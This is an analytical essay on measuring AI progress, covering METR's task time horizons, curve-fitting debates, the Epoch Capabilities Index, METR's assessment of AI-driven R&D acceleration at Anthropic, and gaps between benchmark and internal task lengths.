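When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimates of the task length that two versions of GPT-4 could finish fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. Because GPT-4 is the older model, these revisions make the trend line steeper. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

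The newest measurements are in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update estimates that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold per year.

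Growth at this rate surprised even people who follow the measurements closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range.

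### An S-curve fitted to the same data

To make their case for a levelling-off, Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the curve's steepness and δ₂ sets its timing. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve but found an inflection point far in the future.

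The S-curve fits the 15 horizons with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Early models hardly affect a fit in minutes, because an error of 20% is about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but only about 1 minute for GPT-4. The S-curve therefore mostly describes models from 2024 and 2025. It also has one more parameter than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

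Their more general point, that data alone can't rule out an S-curve, is correct. On an S-curve, the growth rate is δ₁ × (1 − h/γ). When h is a tenth of the ceiling, γ, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, so the doubling time is about 11% longer. That difference is too small to detect in METR's data, where the range of uncertainty for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes. At the inflection point, where h is half of γ, the doubling time is twice its original length, and the slowdown should start to show.

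### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, in which the horizon depends on two technologies:

h(d) = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The first, b, is the base model's ability, which comes from pretraining and ordinary refinement. The second, r, is the ability to reason through a problem before answering, and it counts only for models trained to do that. Each follows its own S-curve. The two are multiplied because reasoning needs a strong base model.

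In this account, base ability grew quickly until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall growth going. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens unless there is another breakthrough.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials for b and r, which gave a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the S-curves. They take this as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But METR's simpler exponential has an error of 340 on the same scale. The two-part exponential can reproduce METR's curve exactly if γ₂ is close to zero, so its error should never be larger. It was larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part exponential to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. These errors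 are therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

Their mathematical argument, in which growth slows as one component after another flattens, is easier to test. If three components start out growing at the same rate, the total grows three times as fast as one component, then twice as fast after the first flattens, then at the same rate as the one that remains. The doubling time should therefore keep getting longer, but METR's doubling times got shorter. The theory can explain this only if a new component, such as reasoning, arrived partway through and grew faster than the others had.

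### Later models against the fitted ceilings

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single S-curve, but it can be estimated because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The models nearest that point in METR's original data are o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July with a horizon of 109 minutes. Half the ceiling was therefore about 100 minutes, which puts the full ceiling at a little over three hours.

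In December 2025, METR measured a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. This was above the ceiling, but the range of uncertainty went down to 110 minutes. Cotra gives the next result, for Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end was above the ceiling.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The warning implies that Mythos measured at least 16 hours, which is nearly five times the ceiling.

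METR measured these two models with the revised tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons. But even if the ceiling were 55% higher, the increase for GPT-5, it would be only about five hours, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and far below 16 hours.

The model with separate base and reasoning abilities allows longer tasks. If METR's original trend had continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, the horizon would have been about six hours in early July 2026, when the two forecasts separate. In this model, reasoning was then about halfway to its ceiling, so its remaining growth could at most double the horizon to about 12 hours, and base ability could add a little more. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is more than three times as long. The new tasks differ from the old ones, and most of their human completion times are estimates, but those estimates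 would have to be badly wrong to bring Astra's horizon below 12 hours.

Both fitted curves have therefore failed as forecasts. Another S-curve fitted to the newer data would have a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. METR objects that such a fit is unreliable while all the data come from the left side of the curve, because small changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously. It reports no sign so far that growth in the horizon is slowing. Growth may still level off, but these data can't show when.

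### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR has few tasks hard enough to test the latest models. Only 31 of the 228 revised tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all the tasks have no valid human timing.

The estimates also depend on details of the analysis. METR's published horizons for o3 range from 78 to 121 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The estimates become more sensitive to these details as models come close to solving all the tasks.

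Uncertainty about one model does much less damage to the doubling time, because the trend covers so many doublings. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes with the revised tasks. This table shows the doubling time between that model and Opus 4.6, 35 months later, for three values in the later model's interval:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Growth since GPT-4 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
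| 5.3 hours | 91× | 5.4 months |
| 12 hours | 206× | 4.5 months |
| 66 hours | 1,131× | 3.4 months |

The highest horizon is twelve times the lowest, but the longest doubling time is only about 60% longer than the shortest. Even the longest is under the seven months in the original paper. The calculation ignores the smaller uncertainty about GPT-4.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested in more detail how uncertainty in human completion times affects the results. METR treats each task's length as exact and uses only successful human attempts. Including the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than it appears from the successful times alone. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between individuals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3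 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. If METR's staff tend to overestimate the times for long tasks that nobody has completed, the true growth would be slower.

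### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on results from 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people.

Over most of the range, difficulty for AI rose steadily with the time a task takes a person, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. Allowing for the flat stretch improved Nguyen and Fithian's predictions on tasks not used in the fitting, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves were almost the same as METR's.

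They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's graph is therefore a good record of how ability has changed, even where its figures in minutes are not quite right.

Ability on this scale has risen along a roughly straight line, and the trend becomes exponential only when METR converts ability to human time. Both descriptions are of the same improvement, as with the invented test of ten problems. Human time is easier for people to understand, but the conversion may not stay regular for tasks that take weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian expect that longer tasks could include another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. Either would change the doubling time even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

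### Success half the time

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so horizons at higher success rates matter too. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If the curve relating its success rate to task length keeps the same shape for shorter tasks, its horizon at 99% would be about 30 seconds.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels. The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects the length of a model's horizon, but has little effect on how fast that horizon grows. The horizon rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes to the three hours that Todd reports for April 2026 in eight months, a doubling time of under three months, although the change of tasks may account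 for part of the increase.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, while METR's method would predict about 60%. Someone who learns which kinds of task a model can handle can therefore get more reliable work from it than its 50% horizon suggests.

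### Mostly software, with answers a program can check

METR's graph can't by itself support the claim, often made with it, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people post the graph online to suggest this. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job: the people it times lack an experienced employee's background knowledge, nearly all the tasks involve software, and most jobs don't consist of well-defined tasks that a program can score.

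METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, though often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a five-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes in some other job.

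For some kinds of task, the time people take isn't a useful measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own results on understanding videos, where the time a task took people had little to do with whether AI succeeded, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If AI succeeds at hour-long tasks about as often as at ten-minute ones, a small improvement in ability can produce a very large increase in the horizon.

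Models are also weak at work that calls for judgment. METR found that they did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For the November 2026 update, METR added tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design a test of AI that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

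These tasks are evidence that AI is weaker at judgment than at programming but is improving at both. There are too few of them to estimate a doubling time. The gap between the two skills matters for forecasts that extend METR's trend to other kinds of work, or that use capability indices to extend it to models METR hasn't tested. Naam criticizes such forecasts because the tasks that AI completes reliably in companies' internal work are much shorter.

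### Longer tasks or longer runs

Another objection is that models may be finishing longer tasks only because developers let them run longer, at greater cost. This came up in AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with David Rein, who worked on the original paper.

The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI spends on it, so part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding. On tasks they complete, AI models are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go instead of correcting it step by step. A model also cannot get a longer horizon by doing more short tasks, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are meant to be single pieces of work, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

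The criticism about cost is more serious. METR limits how much text a model can generate in each run, but checks that the limit is high enough for the model to do its best. Its results therefore show what a model can do with a generous limit, and the cost can differ from one model to the next. Reasoning models use more computing power per answer than earlier models did, which probably accounts for some of the growth in task length since late 2024.

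That would still be an increase in what AI can do, but it might not continue at the same rate, because companies can raise the budget for a task only until the AI costs more than a person. But prices are falling, so a task that is barely affordable with one model should soon become cheap with another. To find out how much of the trend comes from larger budgets, METR could measure old and new models at the same cost per task and compare the doubling time with the one it reports now.

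## Whether progress has sped up: combined indices and data from inside the companies

A change in the time horizon's doubling time could partly reflect METR's choice of tasks. An index that combines many benchmarks depends less on any one of them. The main index of this kind shows that progress sped up in 2024, and METR's inspection of Anthropic suggests that it sped up again in late 2025. It is less clear how far the speedup extends to work that a program can't score.

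### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single benchmark stops being useful once models get close to its ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, joins many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. The core formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

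Here p is a model's expected score, θ is its ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose a is 0.2 for two invented benchmarks, and three models have these results:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Estimated ability |
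|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested | 130 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 140 |
| Z | not tested | 88% | 150 |

X and Z each took a different benchmark, but Y took both. Y's scores show that one benchmark is 10 points harder than the other, which puts Z 20 points above X.

The formula depends only on differences, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

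### The acceleration since 2024

An earlier Epoch analysis found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards. The two models used to set the scale give a similar recent rate. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Sonnet 3.5 and came out about 14 months later, which works out to about 17 points a year.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity in finite time. Predicting later results is a stricter test than fitting past data, because a very flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

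Three of Epoch's four measures had accelerated: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score on maths benchmarks. Two separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch could not tell whether the pace rose once or was still rising.

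All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, so they are not independent evidence that progress has sped up. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

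### What a point is worth

The *Rosetta Stone* paper found that ability rose roughly linearly over time, even though its method uses no information about dates. This result can't show whether progress is linear or exponential, because the ability scale has no natural unit.

In the invented example, every 10 points multiply a model's odds of success by 7.4. A model that gains 10 points a year therefore improves linearly in points and exponentially in odds. One could also replace every score with its exponential and change the formula to match. The straight line would then become an exponential curve, but both scales would predict exactly the same benchmark results, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right.

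The objection also applies, less strongly, to the acceleration. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the later rate nearly double the earlier one. But the comparison assumes that going from 140 to 150 is as large an improvement as going from 120 to 130, and stretching the lower part of the scale could remove the acceleration. Epoch's result is more convincing because growth in METR's horizon, which is measured in units of time, has also sped up.

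### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and much more data than the public has about how they build them. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

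The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these benchmarks to Epoch's, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

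METR's estimates of that ratio depend on the analysis:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The earlier period begins just before Epoch's break in April 2024, so this acceleration would come on top of the one Epoch found. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15, close to Epoch's 15.5, but the match is only suggestive because the scales differ.

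METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Todd's earlier article, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, supports a version of the first explanation, noting that Anthropic had lagged on the index before Claude Mythos Preview and might simply have caught up.

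Todd also suggested that Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Such an increase would give progress only a one-time boost. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data on released models alone could be read as a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, because they continue the faster trend. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data well. Since the faster trend covers only a year, the split between a jump and faster growth depends on a few models.

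### Evidence the public can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

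Other circumstances affect how much to trust the result. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

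Even so, none of METR's published estimates is below 1, which supports some acceleration at Anthropic and counts against a stall. A figure as high as 2, and especially the explanation for it, depends much more on METR's judgment.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It did not find that AI was improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might change.

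Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the extra progress comes from that compute. Counting it separately brings AI's share below 50%. The formula Tadepalli uses gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect. By this rough calculation, AI's share is 55% of 80%, or 44%. The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI for the extra compute, which Anthropic might not have bought without AI to use it. The distinction matters for forecasts because adding compute is much harder than making more copies of a model.

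Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace takes a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra did not take part in METR's project or see the redacted evidence. The argument works backwards from the result:

| Quantity | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Overall capability progress | about 2× |
| Progress in algorithms, since training compute is growing no faster | about 2× to 3× |
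| Researchers' labour when the acceleration began | about 4× to 9× |
| Researchers' labour now, as further improvements get harder to find | perhaps 10× |

The third row is the square of the second because Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally. Progress in algorithms then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress with the same compute takes nine times the labour. A tenfold speed-up would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day.

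Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Her conclusion is reasonable given METR's main estimate, but the interval starts at 1.5, so Anthropic may not have reached the threshold.

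Cotra notes that tenfold is close to the roughly twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff report, but this is weak support. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Counts of code are less subjective, but they don't measure productivity directly. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated what the increase could mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. Kwa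 lowered the estimate to about 2.5 because AI helps less with high-stakes code.

The estimate could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have written by hand. It could be too low because AI also helps with other work. In the formula with an exponent of 0.55, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8. Kwa's figure is therefore not far from a doubling of overall progress but well below Cotra's tenfold, partly because the two use different models of how labour turns into capability.

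If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could compound, though a company can double its pace with AI's help without starting a runaway process. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The findings count against the view that a compute shortage had already made extra labour useless, but compute could still become the bottleneck later. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) had estimated in September that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

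### Choosing experiments

Writing code faster helps less if models choose the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended AI research tasks to test how well models make these choices. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

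Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person.

The trend depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
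| Efficiency in using compute | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Final score relative to the expert | 14.6 months | 14.6 months (no significant change) |

Both rows describe the same models on the same tasks, but they can differ because results improve slowly towards the end of a long research run. If the expert's score rises by only 5% in the second half of the run, a model whose score is always 5% higher than the expert's at the same point will match the expert's final result in half the time. That model is twice as efficient, although its final result is only 5% better.

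TasteVal can also test whether a point on the Epoch index has a fixed value. Before December 2025, efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A point now represents a much larger gain in this skill, so a steady rise on the index can hide faster progress in a particular kind of work.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human solutions had none either. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a component. The tasks evidently reward skilful use of known ideas, but they can't show whether models would find a breakthrough like the transformer.

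The tasks also gave researchers a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two Claude models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The drop was proportionally similar for both models, so there was no sign that progress is slower without a clear score. The benchmark does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

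### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam criticizes the popular charts by comparing two estimates of the length of task that models finish 80% of the time. One converts a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR time horizon. The other comes from the companies' internal work, as described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's technical summary of its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

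Naam also made a less even comparison, using the best model from any developer on 1 September. That model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The conversion from index to horizon explains part of the larger gap. Todd's figure for April 2026 was three hours at 80% success. At the rate METR estimated in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about seven hours by September, not 26.7. An earlier conversion was probably too high as well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the index to predict a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but in November METR estimated a horizon of only about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

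OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on the rest. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A curve like METR's through that result and 80% success at 12 minutes crosses 50% at a little over two hours. The figures may come from slightly different months, but they give this comparison:

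| Kind of work | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | about 7 hours (September, projected) | about 40 hours (November) |
| OpenAI's internal research | about 12 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Ratio | about 35 | about 20 |

So the gap is large even without the conversion from the index. It is smaller at 50% success, and OpenAI's 12-minute horizon could mislead readers, because its agents finish nearly half of three-hour tasks.

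The internal curve is also unusually flat. OpenAI's 50% horizon is about eleven times its 80% horizon, compared with about five and a half times for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, so task length is a poor guide to whether the agents will succeed. The kind of task seems to matter more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

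The two measures cover different kinds of tasks. METR gives a model a self-contained problem that usually comes with an automatic test. A researcher at OpenAI delegates part of a larger project, where the instructions may leave out things that colleagues know and the result has to be useful to somebody. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

The companies and METR may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the code. In their original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If the companies count the time an experienced employee would need, the same task would look several times longer on METR's scale. That could account for much of a 33-fold gap even if both measurements are correct. Part of the gap would still reflect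 a real weakness, because an AI that lacks an employee's background knowledge is less useful to the employer.

A constant 33-fold gap would not change the doubling time. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, and this claim matters more for judging the pace of progress.

Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. In its September report, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. If people respond to better models by delegating harder work of the same length, the measured horizon grows more slowly than the models improve. Testing old and new models on the same sample of internal tasks would separate model improvement from changes in the tasks.

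OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. It also said it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80% success, because OpenAI claimed only that the system could do such tasks, not that it did them reliably.

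### Best performance and reliable performance

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference between what models can do and what they do every time. The test has 544 simple questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. In one, the model has to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Under the strictest measure, a model attempts each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

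The five best of the 18 models in the main comparison got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but passed only 86% of families on average. The last column of this table shows how many families each model would pass if its errors fell at random:

| Model | Single attempts correct | Families passed | Families passed if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
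| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |

Requiring 16 correct answers turns a small error rate into a large failure rate, which explains part of the gap. But every model passed far more families than it would have if its errors were random, because a model often fails repeatedly on the same question. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they got right only sometimes.

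Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these error rates are not typical. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people. On the original question in each family, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, and they were not asked to answer 16 times. Different things were difficult for people and models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, and more reasoning time helped the models much less with images than with text.

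Most of the failures in Naam's comparison are in research and programming, so poor vision can't explain them. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3% of the families on mathematics and procedures. But a long research task has many steps, and a model with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. Small gains in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks possible. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, accuracy on single attempts rose by about 8 percentage points, while the share of families passed rose by 24.
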